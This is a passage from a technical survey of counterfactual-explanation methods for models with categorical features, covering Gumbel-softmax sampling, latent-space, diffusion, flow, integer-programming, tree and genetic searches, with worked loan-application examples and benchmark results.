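The encodings in the previous section change the distances between categories. Other methods keep one-hot vectors but change how the search moves between categories. Some sample categories at random in a way that still lets gradients through. Others search a latent space and rely on a decoder to produce the categories.

### Drawing a category at random

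DiCE's relaxation adjusts the numbers in a one-hot vector directly. Gumbel-softmax instead adjusts a probability $\pi_i$ for each category, then uses those probabilities to draw a sample:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Each $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which can be computed as $-\ln(-\ln u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the sample comes to a one-hot vector.

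Suppose a search gives an applicant's housing a probability of 0.6 for renting, 0.3 for having a mortgage and 0.1 for owning outright. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise values are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding them to the log probabilities gives −0.70, 0.30 and −1.94, so the mortgage wins this draw. Over many draws, renting would win 60% of the time. The temperature doesn't affect which category wins, only how much of the sample it takes:

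| Temperature | Rents | Has a mortgage | Owns outright | Slope for the mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0005 |

The last column shows how much the mortgage's share rises per unit increase in its log probability. The search multiplies the model's gradient by slopes like these to work out how to change the probabilities.

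At a temperature of 5, the sample is close to an even mixture that describes no real applicant. At 0.1, it is almost exactly a mortgage holder, but the slope is about 450 times smaller than at a temperature of 1, so almost none of the model's gradient gets through, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

Low temperatures also make the gradient noisy. In most draws, one category clearly dominates and the slope is near zero, but Zhang and colleagues show that the slope can reach $1/(4\tau)$, which is 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. This happens when two categories nearly tie. For two equally likely categories at that temperature, the slope averages about 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A single draw is therefore an unreliable estimate of the best direction, and averaging many draws takes more calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues start at a higher temperature and lower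 it gradually, stopping short of zero.

### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through version gives the model the winning category as an exact one-hot vector but uses the slopes of the soft sample to calculate the gradient.

Straight-through sampling removes the early stop that makes DiCE miss categories with strong effects, because the model never receives a partial swap. In an earlier example, a renter had a logit of −0.5 and an owner 11.5, and DiCE's hinge loss reached zero when the swap was only one-eighth complete. With straight-through sampling, the loss is 1.5 when "renter" is drawn and zero only when "owner" is drawn.

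Random sampling can also help. Another earlier model gave renters a logit of −1 and owners a logit of 3, but its gradient was zero at the renter's vector, so a search starting there never moved. If the search instead samples the category and gives owning a probability of 0.1, about one draw in ten will be an owner, and the model will approve it.

The drawback is that the straight-through gradient is biased, so even its average over many draws can point the wrong way. For example, a model might have the logit $-1+8\min(a,b)$, where $a$ stands for renting and $b$ for owning. Renters and owners both have a logit of −1, so changing the probability of drawing each category can't improve the prediction, and the correct gradient is zero. But at the renter's vector (1, 0), the logit rises as $b$ increases, so the straight-through gradient pushes the search towards owning. After a draw of "owner",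 it pushes the search towards renting. The search therefore drifts towards equal probabilities, although it never wrongly accepts either category as a valid counterfactual.

| Fault of plain relaxation | Soft Gumbel-softmax sample | Straight-through sample |
|---|---|---|
| The levels may not sum to 1 | Removed | Removed |
| The model evaluates mixtures of categories | Remains, but weaker at low temperatures | Removed |
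| Several features each make part of a swap | Remains, but weaker at low temperatures | Removed |
| A local slope stands in for the effect of a full swap | Remains | Remains |

Rounding at the end of the search can still replace a successful draw with one that fails. If the probabilities are 0.6 for renting and 0.4 for owning, a draw of "owner" may lead to an approval. A program that then returns the most probable category will report "renter", which leads to a rejection. The program has to save the draw that led to the approval.

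### Testing the draws

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) builds this kind of test into the search. It looks for counterfactuals that will stay valid if a bank replaces its model with another that fits the data almost as well. To do this, it approximates the set of such models and requires each counterfactual to get the desired prediction from even the least favourable one.

For categories, ElliCE uses soft Gumbel-softmax samples at a fixed temperature. During the search, it also draws full sets of one-hot categories and pairs them with the current numerical values. The gradient steps end if any of these candidates passes the robustness test. ElliCE then tests a fixed number of further draws in case one is better.

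Sampling makes partial progress useful. If the search has moved only one-eighth of the way from renting to owning, DiCE's rounding always returns a renter. Twenty random draws, each with a one-eighth chance of owning, will include at least one owner 93% of the time. The odds are worse when several categories have to change together. If three features each have an independent one-eighth chance of changing, only about one draw in 500 changes all three.

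ElliCE's main experiments don't show how well this works, because Turbal and colleagues ran the gradient search on datasets with continuous features, such as measurements of wine and banknotes. For datasets with mostly categorical features, they used a different version of ElliCE that picks its counterfactuals from the training data.

### Moving through a latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, which is the input's position in the latent space, and the decoder turns that position back into an input. Training adds random noise to the position, which encourages nearby positions to decode to similar inputs. A search can then move smoothly through the latent space, even if the inputs contain categories.

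REVISE, a 2019 method by Joshi and colleagues, uses gradient descent to search a learned latent space. It encodes the query to get a starting position. At each step, it decodes the current position and calculates a loss from the model's prediction and the distance between the decoded input and the query. The gradient passes back through the model and the decoder to the latent position. When the loss stops improving, the decoder produces the final counterfactual.

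A toy decoder with a single latent number $z$ shows what this changes. Let it produce an income of $35+5z$ thousand pounds and a share of home ownership equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4z}}$$

At $z=-1$ the decoder produces a renter who earns £30,000, and at $z=1$ an owner who earns £40,000. Income and housing change together, as they often do in real data. But at $z=0$ the applicant is half renter and half owner, and a model that takes the decoder's output directly can still approve this mixture. The line also leaves out an owner who earns £30,000, so the search can't show whether buying a home alone would have been enough for approval. Real latent spaces have more dimensions, but they can restrict the search in the same way.

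CCHVAE (also written C-CHVAE) samples random points from a small sphere around the query's latent position instead of taking gradient steps. It decodes the points and checks the model's prediction for each. If none gets the desired prediction, it enlarges the sphere and samples again. This works with any model, including decision trees, but can take many calls to the model. In a ten-dimensional latent space, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024, so the same number of samples covers the space much more thinly.

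In the 2026 comparison by Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, REVISE found a valid counterfactual for nearly every query on the two datasets without categorical features, but for only about 58% of queries on the four datasets with both categorical and numerical features. On Credit Default, one of the datasets, its success rate was 22%, compared with 90% for CCHVAE. This suggests that following gradients through a decoder can still work poorly with categorical features, although the two methods also use different autoencoders.

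### TABCF's decoder

TABCF combines latent search with straight-through sampling. Panagiotou and colleagues turn each feature, numerical or categorical, into a token, which is a list of numbers with the same length for every feature. A transformer, a network that combines information across tokens, encodes the tokens into the latent space, and a second transformer decodes them. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each numerical feature and a Gumbel-softmax draw for each categorical one. The model being explained receives the exact one-hot draw, while the gradient uses the soft sample at a temperature of 1.

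The autoencoder trains for 4,000 passes through the data, on up to about 30,000 records. During training, Panagiotou and colleagues reduce the weight on keeping the latent space orderly from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, because they value accurate reconstruction more. The search then starts at the query's latent position $z_0$ and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps to minimise

$$\max\big(0,1-\mathrm{logit}f(\mathrm{Dec}(z))\big)+\lVert x_0-\mathrm{Dec}(z)\rVert_1+\lVert z_0-z\rVert_2$$

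The first term is DiCE's hinge loss, calculated on the decoded input $\mathrm{Dec}(z)$. The other two terms keep the counterfactual close to the query $x_0$ in both the input space and the latent space.

The design seems to have solved the validity problem for categorical features. In the 2026 comparison, TABCF found a valid counterfactual for at least 99.9% of queries on each of the four mixed datasets. Its failures were on the two datasets with only numerical features, including 38% of queries on HTRU2.

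Panagiotou and colleagues credit the Gumbel-softmax decoder for TABCF's more even use of categories, but they didn't run TABCF with an ordinary decoder. They only varied the weights on the two distance terms, so the transformer or the latent search could also have made the difference.

Some of the categorical changes may even be accidental, because each draw can replace a category that didn't need to change. If eight features each have an independent 5% chance of this, at least one will change in 34% of draws. Switching off the noise for the final decoding would prevent these accidental changes, but it could also undo a random change that made the counterfactual valid. It would be safer to start from the valid draw and restore the original categories one at a time, checking the prediction after each.

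Imprecise decoding of numbers may also be why TABCF still changed most numerical features in the comparisons.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy records into realistic ones. Training corrupts real records over many steps, and a network learns to reverse the corruption. At each corruption step, a categorical feature has a small chance of being replaced by a randomly drawn category.

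Zhang and colleagues' method, Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (TDCE), adds noise to the query and then removes it while steering towards the desired prediction. Earlier work did the same for images by adding the classifier's gradient to each denoising step. Exact steering is impractical for categorical features because it would require the classifier's output for every combination of levels. Eight features with five levels each have 390,625 combinations.

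TDCE replaces the categories with soft Gumbel-softmax samples, so a single gradient calculation covers all the features. If the denoising network gives level $i$ a probability of $\pi_i$ and the classifier's gradient for that level is $g_i$, the guided probability is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,e^{\lambda g_i}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the network gives renting, a mortgage and outright ownership probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gradients are 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda$ at 1, the guided probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The classifier favours outright ownership, but a mortgage comes out ahead because it was more plausible to begin with. After the last step, TDCE keeps the largest value and sets the others to 0.

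The guidance still relies on a local slope, and a badly chosen temperature can bring back feature-type bias. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 5 for each dataset. On Lending Club loans, the categories best matched those of the desired class at 0.3. At very low temperatures, the classifier's gradient no longer reached the categorical feature, and the numerical features mostly controlled the result.

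TDCE's counterfactuals were valid 99% of the time on three datasets and 94% on Adult, compared with 57% to 73% for Wachter's method. TDCE took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per 100 counterfactuals, while the methods that search separately for each query took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. On three of the four datasets, TDCE made much larger changes to numerical features than Wachter's method did, which Zhang and colleagues accept as a trade-off for more realistic results.

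The weak baseline explains part of the gap in validity. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues added a variant of Wachter's method that searches for more realistic inputs. Its validity on Adult was 87%, compared with 57% for the original method, but it made larger changes than TDCE.

The test is also limited for categorical features. The four datasets have only one to three each, and the comparison didn't include DiCE. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the counterfactuals' categories matched the distribution in the desired class, and TDCE was best or tied for best on every dataset. But a method could score perfectly by copying the categories of randomly chosen members of that class, whatever the query, so the score doesn't measure whether an applicant's category needed to change.

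### Producing a counterfactual in one pass

The methods described so far repeat many steps for each query. A network trained in advance can instead produce a counterfactual in a single pass.

DiCoFlex does this with a normalizing flow, the type of generative model that FastDCFlow also uses. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi describe the flow as learning from pairs of similar records in different classes, favoring pairs that differ in few features. For each query in their comparison, DiCoFlex generated up to 100 candidates at once and used the model being explained to select valid ones. It found a valid counterfactual for every query but changed 95% of the numerical features.

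FlowCF, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's own method, addresses this directly. It first pairs each rejected record with its ten nearest neighbours in the accepted class. A network then learns how to get from one to the other, in a different way for each type of feature:

- **Numerical features.** The network predicts a displacement, such as £8,000 more income, and adds it to the original value.
- **Categorical features.** The network predicts a probability for each level of the new category, because adding a displacement to a one-hot vector could give a point between categories.

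A second network, the gate, decides which of these changes to keep. For each feature it produces a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and the result is

$$x'=(1-g)\,x+g\,F(x)$$

where $F(x)$ is the first network's proposal. Training rewards the gate for closing as many features as possible while the prediction still changes. The gate then stays fixed while the first network learns to make smaller changes through the features left open. When FlowCF explains a query, it sets each gate to exactly 0 or 1, so a closed feature keeps its original value to the last digit. Users can also close a gate by hand, for example to stop the method from changing someone's age.

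FlowCF trains a third network, called a surrogate, to imitate the explained model's decisions. It uses the surrogate's gradients in training, so it doesn't need the explained model's gradients. On each dataset, training and explaining 1,000 queries took less than 35 seconds in total.

Training uses partly open gates and mixtures of categories, but the final counterfactual still requires rounding each gate to open or closed and each mixture to a single category. Suppose a person rents, and the network gives renting a probability of 0.4 and two other kinds of housing 0.3 each. The gate may be open because a change is more likely than not, but renting still has the highest probability, so nothing changes.

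FlowCF also chooses each category separately, which can produce impossible combinations. Suppose four of an applicant's ten neighbours are married husbands, three are single and live with their parents, and three are single and live alone. The most common marital status is "single" (six) and the most common family role is "husband" (four), so choosing the most common value for each feature would produce a husband who is single. For numerical features, the network learns an average displacement, so if half the neighbours earn £40,000 and half earn £60,000, it may suggest £50,000, which none of them earns.

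FlowCF's validity was lowest on Credit Default (84%) and Bank Marketing (89%). These have the most categorical features of the six datasets, nine each, but Adult has eight and FlowCF reached 99% there. Rounding may therefore be only part of the cause, and errors in the surrogate could also contribute. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi consider it an advantage that FlowCF never calls the explained model when it produces a counterfactual. But a bank should call the model once to check each counterfactual, since this would catch every invalid result before an applicant received it.

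### What each method needs

All these methods need training data, and most need a generator trained on it. They differ more in how much retraining they need when the explained model is replaced. A VAE or diffusion model that learned only from the data can be reused, while FlowCF has to learn the new model's decisions. CounterNet, another one-pass method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, trains the classifier and the generator together, so it can't explain a model that a bank already uses.

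| Method | Needs the model's gradients | What it trains | New training for a new model | Where errors can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | Yes | No generator | No, but it must recalculate the set of similar models | Too few draws |
| REVISE | Yes | VAE | No | Decoding and rounding |
| CCHVAE | No | Conditional VAE | No | Decoding and rounding |
| TABCF | Yes | Transformer VAE | No | Decoding and random draws |
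| TDCE | Yes | Diffusion model | No | Final rounding |
| DiCoFlex | No | Normalizing flow | Yes, if it learned from the old model's predictions | Small unneeded numerical changes |
| FlowCF | No | Flow network, gate and surrogate | Yes | Rounding and surrogate errors |

### When the generator hides the model

A generator learns which features occur together, so it may change a feature that has little effect on the explained model. On Lending Club loans, Zhang and colleagues found that the credit score dominated the classifier's decision and the loan's length mattered much less. The other methods tended not to change the length, while TDCE changed it often enough to match the distribution in the desired class, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage.

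Someone who wants a realistic example of a successful application may prefer TDCE's result, but someone trying to learn why the model refused them could wrongly conclude from it that the length of the loan was an important reason.

In one example from their test on faces, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi used each method to change a picture until a classifier labelled it male. TABCF turned the hair from blonde to black, REVISE and CCHVAE made the face look older, and FlowCF and DiCE changed only the feature that represents being male. The changes to hair and age could come from the generators, because few men in the training pictures are blonde and most are older. But the classifier may have learned the same associations, in which case its decisions would really depend on hair colour.

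Resetting the changes one at a time would help separate these explanations. If the classifier still labels the face male after the hair returns to blonde, that counterfactual didn't need the darker hair. DiCE does something similar for small numerical changes, and the same test works for categories because each reset restores a valid category. It takes one call to the model per changed feature. The order of the resets can affect the result, because if either of two changes is enough on its own, resetting one makes the other necessary.

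## What is gained by searching categories directly?

Resetting a feature and querying the model again uses only real categories. A search can use only real categories from the start, by swapping one for another and keeping any swap that leads to the desired prediction. Rounding can't undo such a swap, because the model has already evaluated the exact input the search returns.

### Listing every swap

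The simplest direct search tries everything. Suppose an application has eight categorical features with seven levels each. Each feature can change to six other levels, so there are 48 single swaps. There are 28 pairs of features and 36 ways to change both members of a pair, which makes 1,008 double swaps. In general, $p$ features with $L$ levels each allow this many ways to change exactly $k$ of them:

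$$\binom{p}{k}(L-1)^k$$

| Features changed | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 1,008 |
| 3 | 12,096 |
| 4 | 90,720 |
| Any number | 5,764,800 |

A neural network can evaluate the first 1,056 candidates in one batch. DiCE's gradient search runs the model twice in each of at least 500 steps, so it needs about as many evaluations and must also compute gradients.

If none of the 1,056 candidates on the list works, any counterfactual that changes only these features must change at least three of them. DiCE's gradient search can't establish this, because it can miss even a single swap that works, as it did in the earlier example with renting and owning.

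However, the number of combinations to check grows quickly as more features change at once. Twenty features with seven categories each have 6,840 double swaps and 246,240 triple swaps. Numerical features such as income add a further problem because they have too many possible values to list. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) divides each numerical feature into 64 bins and uses the centre of the chosen bin as the new value. The alternative is to run a separate numerical search for every combination of categories, as Wachter and colleagues did for race. Russell (2019) estimated in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that this would take about 4 million runs on a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO.

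### Exact search for linear models

Russell's alternative is a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It applies to models with a linear score, such as logistic regression.

The FICO data contain features that are partly numerical and partly categorical. The number of months since a missed payment, for example, can also take special codes, such as −7 for an applicant with no missed payments and −9 for one with no credit record. Russell gives each such feature $i$ a numerical value $c_i$ between $L_i$ and $U_i$, an indicator $d_{ij}$ for each special state $j$, and an indicator $d_{ic}$ that is 1 when the feature holds an ordinary number. With hats marking the query's values, the programme is

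$$\min_{c,d}\;\sum_i w_i\,|c_i-\hat c_i|+\sum_{i,j}w'_{ij}\,(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})$$

subject to

$$\sum_i a_i c_i+\sum_{i,j}a'_{ij}d_{ij}+b\ge 0$$

$$\sum_j d_{ij}+d_{ic}=1,\qquad d_{ij},\,d_{ic}\in\{0,1\}$$

$$c_i=F_i-l_i+u_i,\qquad 0\le l_i\le(F_i-L_i)\,d_{ic},\qquad 0\le u_i\le(U_i-F_i)\,d_{ic}$$

The first constraint requires the desired decision, taken here as a score of 0 or more. The second requires exactly one active state per feature. In the third line, when a special state is active, $d_{ic}$ is 0, which forces $l_i$ and $u_i$ to 0 and holds $c_i$ at the placeholder $F_i$. When $d_{ic}$ is 1, $c_i$ can take any value in its range. The paper prints the bound on $l_i$ with the opposite sign, which no value could satisfy. An ordinary categorical feature needs only the indicators for its levels.

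The signs of the weights $w'_{ij}$ ensure that every change of state adds a penalty. Russell makes the penalty for entering a state larger when its indicator varies less in the data, so the penalty for entering a state that 1% of applicants hold is about five times that for a state that half of them hold. Mothilal and colleagues object to distances based on how common a category is, and their objection applies here too.

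This example shows how a solver uses the whole-number condition. Suppose an applicant rents and has a logit of −1. Having a mortgage instead would add 0.6 to the logit, owning outright would add 5, and each extra £1,000 of income would add 0.08. A change of housing counts as one unit of change, as does each £10,000 of income.

If the indicators could be fractions, the cheapest solution would be one-fifth of the way to owning, at a cost of 0.2. A relaxed gradient search ends at a similar mixture, which rounds back to renting. The solver treats the 0.2 only as a lower bound and splits the problem in two:

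- **Owning set to 1.** The application succeeds at a cost of 1.
- **Owning set to 0.** Even with fractions allowed, the cheapest solution is £12,500 more income, at a cost of 1.25.

Nothing in the second half can have a cost below 1, so the solver has proved that owning outright is the closest counterfactual. This procedure, called branch and bound, often avoids checking most combinations. But Artelt and Hammer (2019) point out in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* that mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, so the solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

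Russell gets several counterfactuals by solving the problem repeatedly, each time forbidding a change that an earlier one used. On the law-school data, this exposed a bias that the nearest counterfactual did not show. For two students whom the model predicted to do better than average, the closest change was a lower exam score, but a later counterfactual changed only their race. The lists can also become unhelpful, as on the FICO data, where one of the last counterfactuals for an applicant changes 13 features.

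Mothilal and colleagues included Russell's method in their 2020 evaluation of DiCE, but only for linear models.

### Exact search in trees and neural networks

A decision tree has no useful gradient, but its structure makes exact search easy. Each leaf covers one region of possible inputs and gives every input there the same prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) finds the closest point to the query inside each leaf that gives the desired prediction, then keeps the closest of these points.

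In an ordinary decision tree, where each split tests one feature, finding the closest input in a leaf takes almost no calculation. If a leaf accepts incomes from £40,000 to £60,000, an income of £30,000 rises to £40,000 and an income of £50,000 stays the same. An oblique tree splits on weighted sums of features, so each leaf requires a small optimisation problem, with one-hot constraints to ensure that each categorical feature takes exactly one value.

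The result is always valid and as close as possible under the chosen distance. On the Adult data, the search took 0.13 to 0.14 seconds per query for an ordinary tree and 0.57 to 0.81 seconds for an oblique one. These times, from the paper's tables, are longer than the few milliseconds stated in its text.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also ran Feature Tweaking, an older method for trees that handles only numbers. They let it treat one-hot columns as continuous and rounded the results, and only 28% of its counterfactuals on the Adult dataset were valid. This is direct evidence that rounding can fail badly even when the method doesn't use gradient descent, although the test used 20 queries per class and applied Feature Tweaking to categorical data, which it was not designed to handle.

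An exact search finds the closest counterfactual, but the result is only as sensible as the distance measure used. For one 25-year-old in the Adult data, the closest counterfactual changed the person's race, moved their country of origin from the United States to Peru and raised their capital loss from 0 to 1. With race, sex and country fixed, the closest counterfactual gave the person a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and one hour less work per week.

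Forests are much harder to search than single trees, because an input falls into one leaf of every tree and the possible combinations of leaves multiply with each added tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe earlier work that turned the problem into an integer programme, which took seconds or minutes to solve per query even with few features.

Solvers can also handle neural networks built from ReLU units, which output $y=\max(0,z)$. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, one binary variable $s$ per unit is enough:

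$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le z-m(1-s),\qquad y\le Ms$$

When $s$ is 1, these constraints force $y=z$, and when $s$ is 0, they force $y=0$. The whole network then consists of linear constraints and binary choices, so the solver can search it exactly.

The number of units in the network limits this approach. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods and uses a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. With one binary variable per unit, there are about $8\times10^{28}$ combinations. A solver can rule out most of them in groups, but Ahmed and colleagues warn that running time can grow exponentially on deep models. In their tests, ProPlace, a constraint-based method that also seeks robust counterfactuals, took about 12 times as long on this network as on a linear model.

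A solver that runs out of time can still return the best counterfactual it has found and a lower bound on the distance from the input to any counterfactual. A user can then see how much closer to the input a better counterfactual could be.

### Random search and nearest examples

Heuristic searches can't prove that a counterfactual is optimal, but they need only the model's predictions. DiCE's default method, random search, makes 1,000 copies of the input. In each round it changes one randomly chosen feature in every copy to a random value, then checks all the copies. The changes accumulate, and the search always completes at least two rounds, so it normally needs 2,000 or more predictions.

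For the eight-feature example, this is less efficient than the list. A given single swap has a 1 in 56 chance of appearing in each copy, so 1,000 copies will almost certainly include it. A given double swap has only a 1 in 1,568 chance, and two rounds find it 47% of the time, while the list always finds it with about half as many queries.

Setting a random seed makes it impossible to find some counterfactuals that swap two categories at once. The code resets the random number generator to the same seed before it samples each categorical feature, so two features with seven levels always draw the same position in their lists. For example, a copy can never combine the second level of one with the fifth level of the other.

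When the search finds more valid counterfactuals than the user requested, it picks among them at random rather than taking the closest. *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, DiCE's worked example on the Adult data, shows the effect. It starts with a 27-year-old single man with a school education and a blue-collar job, whom a random forest places in the lower income class. In one run, all four counterfactuals gave him an associate degree and raised his age to 61, 67, 72 or 87.

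DiCE can also return the nearest training records that have the desired prediction. For the same man, these records all described married people with a degree, aged between 26 and 28. Such records describe real people, but there may be none that meets the user's conditions. With age restricted to 30 to 50 and weekly hours to 40 to 60, this search found nothing for him. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada saw the same weakness on credit data, where a search of recorded examples succeeded for every query until they fixed 7% of the features, and then failed for every query.

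### Genetic search

A genetic search keeps a population of candidates, scores them and combines them to make new ones. Artelt and Hammer note that genetic algorithms handle categorical features easily because they never need a point between two categories. DiCE's genetic search starts from the nearest training records with the desired prediction and keeps ten candidates for each counterfactual the user requests. Its code cites GeCo, a system by Suciu and others that favours counterfactuals with the fewest changes.

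Each new candidate takes about 40% of its features from one parent and 40% from another. The remaining 20% mutate to random values. The search then scores every candidate, and lower scores are better:

$$\text{shortfall}+0.2\times\text{numerical distance}+0.2\times\text{share of features changed}$$

The shortfall is the probability of the most likely other class minus that of the desired class, or 0 if the candidate is valid.

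Suppose a bank refuses a clerk who rents and earns £30,000, and incomes range from £0 to £100,000. Two records of successful applicants become parents:

| Candidate | Housing | Job | Income | Approval probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Owns | Manager | £30,000 | 0.75 | 0.133 |
| Parent 2 | Mortgage | Clerk | £36,000 | 0.60 | 0.145 |
| Child 1 | Owns | Clerk | £30,000 | 0.62 | 0.067 |
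| Child 2 | Mortgage | Sales | £36,000 | 0.475 | 0.262 |

Child 1 takes its housing and income from the first parent and its job from the second. It differs from the query only in housing, so it scores better than either parent. Child 2 takes its housing and income from the second parent, but its job mutates to sales, and the bank's model would reject Child 2. If the user asked for one counterfactual, the search carries Child 1 into the next generation and fills the other nine places with new children. The search stops when the best score has barely changed for five generations and the leading candidates are valid, or after 500 generations.

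Two apparent coding mistakes weaken DiCE's version. A mutated number always takes the lowest value in its range, because the code passes the minimum as both limits. The code is also meant to choose parents from the better half of the population, but it draws them from a list sorted by feature values instead of by score. In the Adult data, where age is the first column, this favours the youngest candidates.

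The worked example suggests that the genetic search may add little to a nearest-example search. For the 27-year-old man, three of the four results from the genetic search were identical to records that the nearest-example search returned. The genetic search took about 1.8 seconds per query, and the nearest-example search took 0.7.

*Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021) presents ProCE, which measures each candidate's prediction, closeness to typical members of the desired class and distance from the query separately, so there is no need to choose weights for combining them. The distance accounts for estimated causal links between features, such as the link between education and age. The search gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on all three measures and, among those, to the ones least like the rest.

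On the Adult dataset, all counterfactuals from both ProCE and DiCE were valid. However, 96% of ProCE's satisfied two causal rules, that people can't get younger and that more education takes time, compared with 80% of DiCE's. ProCE took 4.8 seconds and DiCE took 7.9, but CERTIFAI, another genetic method, took 13.9, so genetic search is not always faster than DiCE. The paper's statistical tests also look unreliable, because the paper reports a significant difference in validity between ProCE and DiCE on Adult even though both scored 100%.

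### Learning to propose changes

Reinforcement learning moves most of the queries to the explained model into training. CFRL, the method in Alibi, trains a network to propose counterfactuals and rewards it when the explained model gives the desired prediction. A second network learns to predict the reward. The proposing network can be trained using the second network's gradient, so the explained model can be a tree or any other model that returns predictions.

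Once trained, CFRL handles each query in a single pass, but it proposes a point in a latent space, so a decoder still has to produce the categories. Like FlowCF, it has to be retrained for each new model, and its proposals need a final check.

### Using gradients only to rank swaps

Gradients can still save queries if they only suggest which swaps to check. Let $F$ be the model's logit and $g_j$ its slope for level $j$ at the query. Swapping level $a$ for level $b$ lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change is

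$$F(x')-F(x)\approx g_b-g_a$$

One gradient calculation scores all 48 single swaps. Adding the scores of two swaps gives an estimate for each of the 1,008 pairs. The search then runs the model on the few candidates with the best scores and returns only those that change the prediction as required.

The estimate is exact for a linear score like Russell's, but in a neural network it has the same weakness as any local slope, so the ranking can be wrong. Take an applicant with a logit of −1 and three possible swaps, where $a$ is the current level and $b$ the new one:

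| Swap | Contribution to the logit | Estimated gain | True gain | Logit after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $8\min(a,b)$ | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| Contract | $0.5b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Job | $4\max(0,b-a)$ | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The estimate ranks the useless swap first and the only successful one last, so a search that checks only the top two misses the one that works. The ranking can be even less reliable for pairs of swaps, because adding two scores leaves out any interaction between them. In the earlier example where the model approved only if two events changed places, both slopes were zero at the query, so their sum was zero too.

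These errors can make the search miss a counterfactual, but they can't make it return an invalid one, because every result is checked with the model. With 48 swaps, there is little reason to risk missing a counterfactual. Ranking becomes more useful with 246,240 triple swaps, or when each query to the model is slow.

### Costs and measured results

The searches differ in what they promise and in how much of the model they need to see:

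| Search | Model queries per explanation | Guarantee | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single and double swaps | 1,056 in the example | Fewest categorical changes, if one or two are enough | Predictions |
| Integer programme | None | Closest counterfactual, if the solver finishes | All weights |
| Search by leaf | None | Closest counterfactual | The whole tree |
| DiCE, random | Usually 2,000 or more | Valid results only | Predictions |
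| DiCE, genetic | 10 per generation for each counterfactual requested | Valid results only | Predictions and training data |
| Nearest example | One per training record, reusable | Closest recorded example | Predictions and training data |
| CFRL | One to check the result, after training | None before the check | Predictions and training data |
| Gradient-ranked swaps | One per swap checked, plus a gradient | Valid results only | Gradients |

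Ahmed and colleagues tested several direct search methods alongside gradient methods. EMC-COLS repeatedly alters combinations of discrete features. CoGS is a genetic search, although they list it as constraint-based. The results below are for their neural network, with up to 50 queries per dataset, and the times are totals for all the queries.

| Method | COMPAS, valid | COMPAS, features changed | Credit, valid | Credit, features changed | Credit, distance | Credit, seconds |
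|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's | 74% | 1.0 | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| DiCE | 100% | 1.2 | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 |
| CFRL | 84% | 1.0 | 96% | 9.3 | 1.32 | 0.7 |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 116 |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.1 | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |

The clearest gain on the Credit dataset is sparsity. CoGS changed 1.3 features on average, while DiCE, which Ahmed and colleagues list as gradient-based, changed 7.8. CoGS was also more than 200 times faster than DiCE. But EMC-COLS took nearly two minutes, so searching categories directly isn't always fast. CFRL was the fastest but changed the most features, perhaps because its decoding is imprecise.

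This comparison is a weak test of categorical search, because Ahmed and colleagues fixed the demographic features in both datasets. On COMPAS, only a person's criminal history could change.

Their test on German Credit is more relevant because most features in that dataset are categorical. Each method had to find five counterfactuals per query. With the neural network, all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, as were 98% of those from EMC-COLS, so direct search did not improve validity. However, EMC-COLS found closer counterfactuals, with an average distance of 0.80 compared with 1.10 for DiCE, and took 119 seconds compared with 438. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied.

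Furman and colleagues rated DiCE's sparsity more favourably, placing it among the methods that changed the fewest features. Their benchmark contains no genetic search or exact solver, so DiCE wasn't compared with methods like CoGS. It includes SACE, which builds counterfactuals from recorded cases. SACE's counterfactuals were much further from the query than those of the other methods but fitted the data best.

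Neither benchmark includes a baseline that simply lists category swaps and tests each one. Running this baseline on German Credit would show how often changing a single category is enough to change the model's prediction, and how many of the changes in each method's counterfactuals were unnecessary.

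## How can a search build event sequences that obey the rules of a process?

A direct search swaps one real activity for another, but it can still put activities in an order the process doesn't allow. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where patients may enter triage only after giving privacy consent.

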